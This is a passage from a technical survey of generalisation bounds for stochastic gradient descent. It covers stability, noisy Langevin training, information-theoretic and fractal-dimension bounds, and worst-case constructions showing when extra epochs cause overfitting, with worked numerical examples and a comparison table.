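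q² ≤ (8eβ(1 + K)/n) Σ ηₜ² E Rₙ(wₜ).

The factor 1 + K accounts for SGD using each example about K times. When K equal displacements point in the same direction, the square of the total distance is K times the sum of their squared lengths.

The effect on long training depends on how far the training loss can fall. If the loss levels off above zero and the step size is constant, q grows in proportion to ηK and n cancels out, as in the original convex bound. If the step size is 1/√T, the bound on the gap is of order √(K/n). If some model has zero population risk, even a constant step size of up to 1/(2β) gives a bound of order K/n for the average of the parameters over the run. Ignoring constants, this bound is 0.002 after 100 epochs with 50,000 examples and reaches 1 only after 50,000 epochs.

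Lei and Ying also treat convex losses that are not smooth, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines. With these losses, steps on shared examples can push the runs apart, so the steps must be much smaller. They obtain an excess risk of order 1/√n with T = n² steps, or n epochs, and a step size proportional to T^(−3/4). For 50,000 examples, this takes 50,000 epochs, and the step sizes sum to only about 224 times the constant of proportionality.

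Replacing L with the training loss helps much less with non-convex losses, where the bound still grows exponentially with constant steps. With shrinking steps, however, the same approach works for full-batch gradient descent, which Hardt and colleagues' argument could not cover. In *Beyond Lipschitz*, Nikolakakis, Haddadpour and colleagues (2022) proved a stability bound for full-batch gradient descent without a Lipschitz constant, for steps of at most C/t with βC < 1. With βC = 0.5 and 50,000 examples, their bound after 100 steps is about 0.011 times the initial training loss. A stability guarantee therefore does not require random sampling, although the steps in this example add up to only 2.6/β.

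### Separable data

The bound of order K/n can improve further if the gradient shrinks faster than the square root of the loss. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (Schliserman and Koren, 2022) uses this for linear classifiers on separable data. Each example has an input x of length at most 1 and a label y of +1 or −1. The data are separable with margin b if some unit vector u satisfies y(u·x) ≥ b for every example the distribution can produce.

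The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), has a gradient no longer than the loss itself. At a loss of 0.0001, this limits the gradient length to 0.0001, whereas the general inequality with β = 1 allows 0.014. Putting the sharper limit into the averaging argument gives an average distance of at most

(η/n) Σ E Rₙ(wₜ).

(The factor of 2 disappears because Schliserman and Koren remove an example instead of replacing it.) The sum of the training losses stays small because SGD can reach a very low loss without moving far. A vector of length log(T)/b in the direction of u already has a loss of at most 1/T on every example. From this, Schliserman and Koren show that the sum is at most (log T)²/(2ηb²) + 1. The gap in logistic loss is then at most

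((log T)²/b² + 2η)/n

for the average of the parameters along the run, with any constant step size up to 1/2. With b = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, this is 0.23 after one epoch and 0.48 after 100. It reaches 1 after about 100,000 epochs.

Each further reduction in training loss slows the growth of the stability bound, so low training loss is compatible with a small generalisation gap here. But the result requires a linear model and a margin that also holds for new examples, which rules out random label noise.

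The growth rate also depends on the tail of the loss, or how fast the loss falls for confidently correct predictions. For a loss that falls like 1/x, the test loss bound in Schliserman and Koren has two parts, of order T^(−1/3) and T^(2/3)/n. Their sum is smallest after about n steps, or one epoch of SGD, where it is of order n^(−1/3). Stopping early gives a better guarantee here, because margin theory gives no useful guarantee for the direction that training approaches in the long run with this loss. A loss that falls faster than exponentially makes the stability bound slightly worse, because its gradient is larger relative to the loss.

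### Homogeneous networks

Requiring step sizes to shrink as 1/t is a severe restriction for non-convex losses. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) relaxes it for networks whose output is multiplied by a^H whenever all weights are multiplied by a positive number a. A network with three ordinary layers of rectified linear units and no bias terms has H = 3. Adding any number of layers with normalised weights before these three does not change H.

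Rescaling all the weights does not change which class such a network predicts, so only the direction of the weight vector matters. Ma and colleagues therefore measure both losses after rescaling the weights to length 1. They show that a step of size η on w moves the direction as much as a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) would on the rescaled weights. Their main loss is zero for correct predictions and grows with the size of the output for wrong ones. Training on this loss tends to shrink the weights. With H = 3, the step size can fall as slowly as 1/√t if the weights also shrink like 1/√t, because the effective step size is then of order 1/t. The original non-convex argument then applies to the direction.

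The gap is at most of order T^(m/(m+1))/n if the loss is smooth, so it vanishes with more data as long as T grows more slowly than n^(1+1/m). The number m depends on the problem:

m = (4c₂/r)(M + β/H),

where M is the largest loss that rescaled weights can have on any example, r is their lowest population risk, and c₂ ≥ 1 depends on the step sizes. Since M is at least r, m is always greater than 4. The number of epochs must therefore grow more slowly than n^(1/4), which is 15 for 50,000 examples. In an example that Ma and colleagues use to show that their conditions are compatible, the constants give m ≈ 34, and n^(1/34) is only 1.4. A version of the theorem without a Lipschitz constant raises this to about 1.6.

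In the paper's experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the larger steps, of order 1/√t, reached higher accuracy than steps of order 1/t. But the theorem also assumes that the training loss never falls below half the lowest population risk, and that this risk is above zero. It therefore does not apply to a network that fits every training example, the case that most needs explaining.

### Preconditioning and momentum

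The remaining two results from 2026 concern changes to the SGD update. Preconditioned SGD multiplies each gradient by a matrix P, so it can take longer steps in some directions than in others. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (Vary, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method over multiple passes through the data. The main difficulty was the reuse of examples, which had limited earlier on-average analyses of this kind to one pass. The paper splits the effect of a reused example into ordinary gradient noise and a correction that depends on the distance between the two runs. For strongly convex losses, each step also pulls the runs together, and with enough training examples this pull outweighs the correction.

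In their bound, the effective dimension, tr(H⁻¹Σ), takes the place of a worst-case gradient. Here H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, Σ describes the gradient noise, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, and the noise variance equals the curvature in ten directions and is zero in the others. The effective dimension is then 10. With P = H⁻¹ and step sizes that eventually shrink as 1/t, the excess risk is of order

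tr(H⁻¹Σ) · (1/T + 1/√(nT) + 1/n).

This bound does not grow with the number of epochs, for the same reason as the original strongly convex bound. Vary and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order of tr(H⁻¹Σ)/n for every distribution in the class they consider. A badly chosen P can make the risk after a single pass arbitrarily worse.

Momentum carries a fraction θ of each step over into the next. Hardt and colleagues had suspected that it speeds up training at the expense of generalisation. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, extended the argument based on training loss to convex problems with momentum. For the standard form of momentum, the average squared distance is at most

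q² ≤ [2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ)³ + K/(1 − θ)²] · (8eβη²/n) Σ E Rₙ(wₜ).

At θ = 0, this matches the earlier result for plain SGD up to a constant. Lei and colleagues conclude that momentum increases the distance by at most a factor of order (1 − θ)^(−3/2), which is about 32 for the common choice θ = 0.9.

That comparison keeps η fixed, although momentum also makes the steps longer. Each gradient eventually moves the parameters by η/(1 − θ) times its length, or 10η times for θ = 0.9. If η is reduced to compensate and the training losses are the same, momentum raises the bound on the distance by a factor of 4.9 after one epoch but only 1.3 after 100. The theorem requires small steps, with η at most 0.0025/β at θ = 0.9. For longer runs, Lei and colleagues shrink the step size in proportion to 1/K, which keeps the total step length the same for any number of epochs. They obtain an excess risk of order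 √(R(w*)/n) if the lowest population risk R(w*) is at least 1/n.

### The rates compared

The table gives the rates for n = 50,000 and one example per step. Constants are set to 1 unless the table gives a value, so the entries compare how the bounds grow and are not guarantees for any particular model. The entries for Vary and colleagues bound the excess risk, and the others show the order of the bound on the gap. Every bound that allows a constant step size requires a convex loss, so none of them covers a neural network trained with a constant step size.

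| Result | Loss | Step size | Rate | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | Reaches 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | Non-convex, βc = 1 | c/t | √T/n | 0.0045 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 50,000 epochs |
| Kuzborskij and Lampert | Convex, noiseless gradients | c/√t | T^(1/4)/n | 0.0003 | not covered | not covered | one pass only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Non-convex | c/(t log t) | √(log T/n) | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.018 | never in practice |
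| Lei and Ying | Convex, lowest risk above zero | 1/√T | √(K/n) | 0.0045 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 50,000 epochs |
| Lei and Ying | Convex, lowest risk zero | constant | K/n | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 50,000 epochs |
| Lei and colleagues | As above, with momentum θ = 0.9 | constant | (10 + K)/n | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 50,000 epochs |
| Schliserman and Koren | Logistic, separable, b = 1 | constant | (log T)²/n | 0.0023 | 0.0034 | 0.0048 | never in practice |
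| Schliserman and Koren | Tail 1/x, separable, b = 1 | constant | T^(2/3)/n | 0.027 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 224 epochs |
| Ma and colleagues | Homogeneous network, m = 4 | 1/√t | T^(4/5)/n | 0.11 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 15 epochs |
| Ma and colleagues | Homogeneous network, m = 34 | 1/√t | T^(34/35)/n | 0.73 | 6.9 | 64 | 1.4 epochs |
| Vary and colleagues | Strongly convex, effective dimension 100 | 1/t | 100(1/T + 1/√(nT) + 1/n) | 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | never |

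## Bounds that stop growing with the number of steps

For strongly convex losses, the stability bound levels off because every step on a shared example pulls the two runs closer together. This generally doesn't happen with the training loss of a neural network. For non-convex losses, researchers have removed the number of steps T from the bound in three ways: adding random noise to every update, assuming that the loss rises steeply far from the origin, or bounding the generalisation gap for the whole set of points that training visits in the long run.

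### How much a noisy step reveals

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is SGD with Gaussian noise added to each update:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇f(wₜ; zᵢ) + ξₜ,

where each coordinate of ξₜ has variance σ². The noise partly hides what the gradient would otherwise reveal about the example. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, turned this into a bound using the mutual information I(S; W) between the training set S and the final parameters W. Mutual information measures how much knowing W reduces uncertainty about S, and it is zero if W does not depend on S.

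These bounds build on a theorem of Xu and Raginsky, which limits the expected gap to √(2R²I(S; W)/n). Here R measures how much the loss varies across examples, and is at most 1/2 for losses between 0 and 1. With R = 1/2 and 50,000 examples, the theorem guarantees an expected gap of at most 0.1 only if I(S; W) is at most 1,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 0.02 nats per example. One label from ten equally common classes contains 2.3 nats, so the bound is vacuous for a network that has stored all its training labels.

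To bound I(S; W) for SGLD, Pensia and colleagues first replace W by the whole path w₁, …, w_T, which carries at least as much information. The chain rule of mutual information then splits the total into one term per step, namely what wₜ₊₁ reveals about the latest example to someone who already knows wₜ. The gradient contributes a signal of length at most ηL, and the noise blurs it. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so with d parameters one step reveals at most

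(d/2) log(1 + η²L²/(dσ²)) ≤ η²L²/(2σ²).

Adding up the steps gives

|gap| ≤ √[(R²/n) Σ ηₜ²L²/σₜ²].

This bound requires neither convexity nor smoothness. With L = 1, η = 0.1 and the common choice σ = √η, each step adds at most 0.05 nats of information, and each epoch adds at most 2,500. After K epochs the bound is 0.16√K, which reaches 1 at epoch 40. The uniform stability bound for convex losses reached 1 after five epochs at the same step size.

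*Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (2023) points out that the sum keeps growing because it covers the whole path, although only the final parameters matter. With the loss (w − z)²/2 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the influence of earlier examples on w by 0.9. After 50 steps, an example has 0.5% of its original influence, and noise from later steps masks most of what remains. The sum still counts all the information w gained from the example when SGD used it, and counts it again in every later epoch.

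With a million parameters and the values above, the noise also moves the parameters by about 316 per step, while the gradient moves them by at most 0.1. For convex losses, Pensia and colleagues added the optimisation error to their bound and tuned the step size and the noise together. As T grows, their bound on the excess risk tends to 2√(DLR) · (d/n)^(1/4), where D is the largest possible distance from the starting point to a minimiser. For D = L = 1, R = 1/2 and only 1,000 parameters, this limit is 0.53 with 50,000 examples. The corresponding bound for SGD without noise was below 0.01.

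Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, replaced L with the actual gradient lengths during training and improved the rate from 1/√n to 1/n. Gradients tend to be short late in training, so the bound grows little there. They also found that the sum of squared gradient lengths was significantly higher when they trained on random labels. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) that refinements of the information-theoretic approach have given non-vacuous bounds for SGLD on modern deep networks.

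### Noise that brings two runs back together

To stop the growth, a proof has to account for how the influence of earlier steps fades in noisy training. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) did this in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* by again comparing two runs whose training sets differ in one example. They assume a smooth loss with Lipschitz constant L and add weight decay μ. The noise has variance 2ητ in each coordinate, where τ is the temperature.

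Each run's expected loss depends only on the probability distribution of its parameters, so the proof can pair the random noise of the two runs in any convenient way. The smallest average distance that any pairing achieves is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. Farghly and Rebeschini use a pairing in which the noise in one run is the mirror image of the noise in the other. The distance between the runs then fluctuates at random, while weight decay keeps it from becoming large, so the runs eventually meet. After that, they receive identical noise and stay together until SGD picks the differing example.

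On average, a step on shared examples therefore shrinks the distance by a factor e^(−η/C), even though the loss is not convex. (The proof measures distance on a scale adapted to the loss.) A batch of k examples contains the differing one with probability k/n, and the distance then grows by at most 2ηL. Together,

next distance ≤ [k/n + (1 − k/n)e^(−η/C)] × current distance + 2ηLk/n.

This is essentially the recursion for strongly convex losses with 1/C in place of γ. The distance levels off at about 2LCk/(n − k), however long training runs. The proof fails for full-batch training because every step uses the differing example, so no step is guaranteed to shrink the distance.

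The difficulty is the size of C. If μ is smaller than the smoothness constant β, C contains the factor

exp[2L²(β − μ)/(τμ²)].

For L = β = τ = 1 and μ = 0.1, this factor is e^180. At μ = 0.5 it is only 55, but with 50,000 examples and a batch size of one, the final bound on the gap is still about 11. At μ = 1 the bound falls to 0.0014, but a penalty that strong makes the whole objective convex.

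Those values are for an idealised process in which the noise acts continuously. Real SGLD takes discrete steps, which adds a term of order √(ηd) to k/n in the bound. To keep this term as small as 1/n, Farghly and Rebeschini set η proportional to 1/(n²d). For a million parameters and 50,000 examples, η is 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ times a constant. After 100 epochs the step sizes would add up to 2 × 10⁻⁹ times the same constant, so the parameters would hardly have moved.

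Li and colleagues had earlier proved a bound that levels off for continuous, full-batch Langevin dynamics. For a bounded loss plus weight decay, it approaches

(2CL e^(4C/τ)/n) · √(1/(τμ)),

where C is now the largest possible loss. With C = L = 1, μ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the limit is 0.022 at τ = 1 but 1.7 at τ = 0.5. A temperature of 1 leaves little room for learning. In the long run, the process visits parameter settings with a density proportional to exp(−loss/τ), so a setting with a loss of 0 is only 2.7 times as likely as one with a loss of 1 and the same penalty.

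Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, removed this exponential dependence. With probability at least 1 − δ, their bound on the gap at any time during training is

√[(E Rₙ(w₀)/τ + log(1/δ))/n],

where w₀ is the random starting point. It contains no training time, number of parameters or gradient length, and it does not require the process to have settled down. With an initial loss of 1, δ = 0.05 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 0.10 at τ = 0.002. It becomes vacuous at about τ = 0.00002.

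The result applies to infinitely small steps on the full training loss, with light regularisation or bounded parameters. The temperature still limits how well the model can fit. Around a bowl-shaped minimum, noise at temperature τ raises the average training loss by τ/2 for every curved direction. At τ = 0.002, 1,000 curved directions would raise the average loss by 1, far more than the guaranteed bound of 0.10 on the gap.

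### Losses that rise far from the origin

Weight decay keeps the runs in these proofs from drifting apart, but a more general condition can do the same job. Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, assume that for any two parameter settings u and v and any example,

(∇f(u) − ∇f(v))·(u − v) ≥ m‖u − v‖² − s,

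with constants m > 0 and s. If s = 0, this is strong convexity. If s is positive, the loss may have hills and valleys, but two runs that are far enough apart still move towards each other. A loss with a Lipschitz constant cannot satisfy the condition on its own, because its gradient never becomes strong enough. A quadratic penalty can supply what is missing.

Whether SGD needs added noise depends on the shape of the loss:

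| Loss | Added noise | Bound as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | none | falls like 1/n |
| Non-convex, condition above | required | falls like 1/n |
| Non-convex, condition above | none | levels off above zero |
| Convex, with m‖u − v‖^p in place of m‖u − v‖² − s, for 1 < p < 2 | none | falls like 1/n^(1/p) |

None of these bounds grows with the number of steps, and all allow a constant step size if it is small enough. The bound in the last row applies only in the limit of infinitely long training. The bound in the second row holds for any noise, Gaussian or not, that has mean zero, finite variance and a continuous density that is positive everywhere.

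In the third row, the term 2s/m in the bound on the squared distance between the two runs does not vanish. A loss with one parameter shows why. Let the loss have minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, with gradient −w for |w| up to 1/2, w − 1 to the right of that and w + 1 to the left. Suppose SGD starts at 0, where the gradient is zero, and all examples share this loss except one, which adds a slight tilt to the left in S and to the right in S′. The first time SGD picks the tilted example, it moves one run slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right. The runs then move to different minima and stay about 2 apart, however many examples there are. The term therefore reflects a real separation between the runs, although with the best choice of m and s it is 8, twice the squared distance of 4.

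Noise solves this problem by letting both runs cross the hill occasionally, so that each eventually spends about half its time in each valley. At low temperatures, the time between crossings grows roughly like exp(h/τ), where h is the height of the hill. In the example h = 1/4, so at τ = 0.01 a crossing takes on the order of e²⁵, or 70 billion, units of training time. These long waits are why bounds for noisy training so often contain exponential constants. Zhu and colleagues' explicit estimate of how quickly two runs come together under Gaussian noise, for example, contains a factor of the form exp(−constant/η²).

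Their theorems also bound the gap in a substitute loss rather than in the training loss. The proof requires a loss with a Lipschitz constant, and the training loss has none because the condition above makes its slope grow without limit. Farghly and Rebeschini do not need the substitute under a similar condition, but their constants then generally grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

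### The set of points that training visits

A bound can also leave out time by covering every point that training might reach in the long run. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, describe a common form for such results. Up to constants, the largest gap anywhere in the visited set is at most

√[(complexity of the set + dependence of the set on the data + log(1/δ))/n].

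One measure of complexity is the Minkowski dimension d. The number of balls of radius r needed to cover the set grows roughly as r^(−d) as r shrinks, so halving r doubles the number for a line and quadruples it for a flat surface. The dimension need not be a whole number. If the loss is Lipschitz, the gap changes little within a small ball, so bounding it at the centres nearly bounds it over the whole set. For a set fixed in advance, with Lipschitz constant L = 1, losses between 0 and 1 and n examples, the survey gives a bound of about √(2d(log n)/n). With 50,000 examples, this bound is about 0.07 for a set of dimension 10 and reaches 1 at a dimension of about 2,300.

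A finite run visits finitely many points, and a finite set has dimension zero, so these bounds mainly apply to the long-run limit. The survey also covers measures for finite paths. One takes the shortest tree connecting the visited points, raises each edge length to a power and sums the results, so tightly clustered points contribute little.

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies the dimension approach to large constant step sizes η. Networks often train at the edge of stability, where the sharpness stays around 2/η. Above that value, a step increases small displacements in the sharpest direction. The parameters may then never settle at one point, even if they stay within a bounded region. Tuci and colleagues study the random attractor, which is the set that training approaches from every starting point when the sequence of batches is fixed.

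They bound the attractor's dimension by comparing expansion with contraction. Near w, one step multiplies a small displacement by the matrix I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch loss. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the logarithms of this matrix's stretching factors, each taken at its largest over the attractor and averaged over batches. The "sharpness dimension" is the number of λs that can be added in order before the sum falls below zero, plus the last nonnegative sum divided by the absolute value of the next λ. With λ = 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the first two sum to 0.1 and all three sum to −0.3, so small areas can expand but small volumes shrink, and the dimension is 2 + 0.1/0.4 = 2.25.

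For losses between 0 and B, the largest gap on the attractor is, with high probability, at most

2Lr + 2B√[4 · dimension · log(1/r)/n] + (I∞ + log(1/δ))/√n + constant · B²/√n,

for any small enough radius r. The term I∞ is a form of mutual information between the attractor and the training set. With B = 1, r = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the second term alone makes the bound vacuous once the dimension exceeds about 680.

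Large networks could easily exceed that. A direction in which the loss is flat has a stretching factor of 1 and a logarithm of 0, so it adds a full dimension. Weight decay helps only slightly. With a typical coefficient of 0.0005 and η = 0.1, it gives each flat direction a logarithm of −0.00005. Ten directions that expand by 10% per step would offset the contraction of about 19,000 flat ones. A sharpness dimension below the number of parameters, which Tuci and colleagues emphasise, is therefore still far from a useful guarantee.

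Their experimental results are correlations between the sharpness dimension and the generalisation gap, not values of the bound. In a network with 12,960 parameters trained on MNIST, the dimension tracked the gap across 25 combinations of step size and batch size better than the other measures they tried. Estimates of the dimension also correlated with the gap for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The MNIST network used rectified linear units, whose kinks violate the theorem's smoothness assumption.

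The term I∞ is a more basic obstacle. Leroux and colleagues warn that such terms are "essentially intractable" for SGD or Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter) on deep networks, so a bound that contains one cannot be evaluated even if its dimension is known. One can replace the term by assuming that the whole visited set is stable when training examples change, but the rate then becomes the cube root of the stability constant. If that constant is 1/n, with B = L = 1, r = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the bound is vacuous for dimensions above about 15. Proving the required stability for SGD could also bring T back into the bound.

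### Virtual noise for ordinary SGD

Practitioners rarely add Gaussian noise to their updates, and Pensia and colleagues state that their result does not apply to plain SGD. The mutual information between the training set and SGD's final parameters can even be infinite, because exact real numbers can encode any amount of data. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, responded by adding the noise only in the proof. They keep the real path and define a perturbed copy w̃ next to it:

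w̃ₜ₊₁ = w̃ₜ − ηₜ∇f(wₜ; zᵢ) + ξₜ.

The gradient is still the one at the real point wₜ, so the copy is simply the real path plus accumulated noise. The argument of Pensia and colleagues bounds the gap for the copy. Returning to the real parameters costs a penalty, which depends on how differently the noise changes the training loss and the test loss at the end of the run. This gives

|gap| ≤ √[(4R²/n) Σ (ηₜ²/σₜ²) E(Γₜ + Vₜ)] + penalty.

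Here Γₜ measures how much the noise changes the gradient of the population risk, and Vₜ is the average squared difference between the batch gradient and that population gradient. More noise reduces the factor ηₜ²/σₜ² but increases Γₜ and usually the penalty. If the final parameters lie in a flat region, the penalty is small even with substantial noise.

The virtual noise does not stop the bound from growing with T. For a single pass with one example per step, Neu and colleagues do not obtain a bound that vanishes as n grows at the standard step size of order 1/√n. With steps of order 1/n, the bound is of order n^(−1/3), or 0.027 for 50,000 examples if constants are ignored. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) notes that Vₜ also includes bias over several epochs. Once a network fits every example exactly, the training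 gradients are zero and the parameters stop moving. The population gradient is generally not zero, so Vₜ stays positive and the sum keeps growing.

Haghifam and colleagues showed that the method also has a theoretical limit, by studying full-batch gradient descent on convex Lipschitz losses over a bounded region. With about n² small steps, stability arguments prove an excess risk of order 1/√n, the best possible rate. They constructed problems in which the mutual information is too large for information-theoretic bounds to reach that rate. Adding Gaussian noise to the final parameters does not help, because enough noise to lower the mutual information sufficiently increases the loss too much. These are worst-case problems, so the result does not rule out useful bounds for real networks, but Haghifam and colleagues say that it casts doubt on using Gaussian noise to study deep learning.

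Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, obtained much tighter bounds by letting the perturbation depend on the whole training process, including the data and the final parameters. They can then direct the perturbation along flat directions, where it changes the loss little. They also choose it so that the sum over steps reduces to a single term, which depends on how widely the final parameters vary across independent runs. The number of steps no longer appears in the bound, although longer training can still increase this variation.

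For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound was only a few percentage points above the generalisation gap measured with a capped cross-entropy loss. Both the bound and the gap fell as batches became smaller, whereas an earlier virtual-noise bound rose.

But the penalty term makes up almost all of the new bound, and it depends heavily on the population gradient at the final parameters. Peng and colleagues had to estimate this gradient from validation data, which they call the major limitation of their bound. Anyone with such data could estimate the test loss directly. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that flatness is related to the generalisation gap than as a way to bound that gap from training data alone.

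The same technique overcomes the counterexample of Haghifam and colleagues and recovers the 1/√n rate for gradient descent. It bounds the generalisation gap in that setting by 8L²η(√T + T/n), which matches an existing stability bound up to a constant. With L = 1, n = 50,000, T = n² and η = n^(−3/2), the bound is 0.07. At a fixed step size, however, it again grows with T.

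## Worst-case problems in which extra epochs do harm

The stability bounds could grow with training time because the proofs are loose, or because SGD overfits on some problems that meet the bounds' assumptions. Researchers test this by constructing the worst problems for SGD that the assumptions allow. For smooth convex losses, SGD's instability does grow with training time on some of these problems, although this does not always increase the test loss. For convex losses with kinks, a single extra epoch can undo the progress SGD made in the first.

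### Smooth convex losses

The generalisation gap can grow with the number of epochs even in a problem with one parameter. Let the loss be −yw, where y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and start at w = 0. Each step adds ηy to w, so after K epochs w = ηKnȳ, where ȳ is the average of y over the n training examples. The training loss is −ȳw = −ηKnȳ², which averages −ηK over random training sets. The population risk is zero for every w, so the expected gap is ηK, half of the bound 2L²ηK that Hardt and colleagues proved for convex losses (here L = 1). The extra epochs do no harm, because they widen the gap only by lowering the training loss.

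Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, used a similar idea to show that the bound on uniform stability is tight up to a constant. Their loss is bowl-shaped but flat in one direction, v. The two training sets differ in one example, whose loss slopes in opposite directions along v in the two sets. Whenever SGD picks this example, the two runs move apart by η, and no other example has a slope along v to bring them back. The expected distance is therefore the sum of the step sizes divided by n. For strongly convex losses, they found a case with ε of at least 1/(16γn), so the bound of order 1/(γn) is also tight up to constants.

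Extra epochs become harmful when the one-parameter problem has a slight curvature, so that the loss is λw²/2 − yw. The population risk is λw²/2, which is minimised at w = 0. If λ = 1/(ηT), then w reaches about 0.63ȳηT after T steps, and the excess risk averages about 0.2ηK. With η = 0.1, this is 0.02 after one epoch, 0.2 after 10 and 2 after 100.

However, each of these values comes from a different problem, because λ depends on T. For any fixed λ, w approaches ȳ/λ and the excess risk levels off at 1/(2λn). With λ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, it never rises much above 0.001. A lower bound that grows with T means that for every training time there is some problem on which SGD does that badly, but the problem can change with the training time, so SGD need not keep getting worse on any one of them.

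In *Generalization Lower Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2025) proved general lower bounds on the excess risk for smooth convex losses. If no model minimises the loss on every example at once, these bounds depend on the step size η and training time T in the same way as the known upper bounds, however long training runs, so more training can cause overfitting.

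It is less clear whether extra epochs do harm when some model fits every example exactly. In an earlier version of the paper, *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2023), the upper and lower bounds match as long as ηT is at most of order n, but not for longer training. That version conjectures that the upper bounds are too pessimistic for longer training and that the excess risk stays of order 1/n, and supports this with two special cases. With η = 0.1 and one example per step, ηT reaches n after ten epochs, so for these problems it is unknown whether training far beyond that point can do harm. The published abstract concludes from the mismatch between the bounds that longer training does hurt, but the mismatch leaves the question open.

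Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, object that lower bounds of this kind let the parameters and losses grow without limit, which can make a problem impossible to learn by any method. The one-parameter example has the same weakness, because w has to travel about 140 to reach an excess risk of 0.2 after ten epochs. If w had to stay between −1 and 1, the excess risk could not exceed 0.00001. It is still an open question how much harm extra epochs can do when the losses are smooth and convex and the parameters are bounded.

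### Non-convex losses

For non-convex losses and step sizes of c/t, Hardt and colleagues' bound is of order T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. Zhang and colleagues state a tighter bound of order T^(βc)/n^(1+βc), or K^(βc)/n after K epochs. With βc = 1/2, 50,000 examples and 100 epochs, the tighter bound would lower the rate from 0.0034 to 0.0002. Zhang and colleagues also give an example that matches the new rate when βc is small.

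But the proof of the improvement contains an error. It needs the expected distance between the runs when SGD first picks the differing example at step t. Instead, it uses a bound for the case where SGD has not picked that example by step t and may do so later. That bound leaves out the separation that picking the example is certain to add at step t.

A hill-shaped loss is a counterexample to the stated bound. Let w be a single parameter, and let the loss on every shared example have gradient −w between −1 and 1 and constant slope beyond, falling on both sides of 0. The differing example adds a slope of −1 in one training set and +1 in the other. Both runs start at the top of the hill and stay there until SGD picks this example. If the step size at step t is 1/(2t) and SGD first picks the example at step t, the runs move 1/t apart. The hill then multiplies that distance by about √(T/t) by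 step T, as long as both runs stay between −1 and 1.

With 50,000 examples and two epochs, the runs end at least 2 apart if SGD picks the differing example within the first 28 steps. The expected distance is therefore at least 2 × 28/50,000, or 0.0011, whereas the theorem would limit it to 0.00011. The number of early steps that lead to this separation grows like T^(1/3), the same growth that Hardt and colleagues' exponent gives for βc = 1/2. Their original rate therefore cannot be improved in this way.

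A constant step size makes the instability much worse. Zhang and colleagues constructed a non-convex problem in which ε is at least exp(aT/2)/n² for some constant a > 0. On the hill with η = 0.1, the first pick separates the runs by 0.2. The distance then grows by 10% per step and reaches 2 after about 25 steps. By the end of the first epoch, the runs are almost certainly on opposite sides. Assuming only smoothness and bounded gradients is therefore not enough to rule out this instability.

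This is still instability and not overfitting, because both sides of the hill are equally good if nearly all new examples have the same symmetric loss. To show that SGD overfits, a construction must also lead it to a point with low loss on the training set but high loss on new data.

### What kinks change

The convex stability proof uses the fact that a step on a shared example cannot push the two runs apart if the loss is smooth. This guarantee fails when the loss has a kink. With the loss |w| and η = 0.1, runs at 0.01 and −0.01 move to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18.

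In *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) bounded how far steps on shared examples can push the two runs apart. Even without smoothness, convexity guarantees that each such step adds at most η²‖g‖² to the squared distance between the runs, where g is the difference between their gradients. This is at most 4η²L², because neither gradient is longer than L. After T such steps, the squared distance is at most 4η²L²T, so the distance is at most 2ηL√T. Steps on the differing example add a term of order ηT/n, as they do for smooth losses.

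For K epochs, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is of order η(√(Kn) + K). With 50,000 examples and ten epochs, the new term, √(Kn), is 707, about 70 times the old term, K. At the usual one-pass step size, η = 1/√n, the bound is already vacuous after one epoch.

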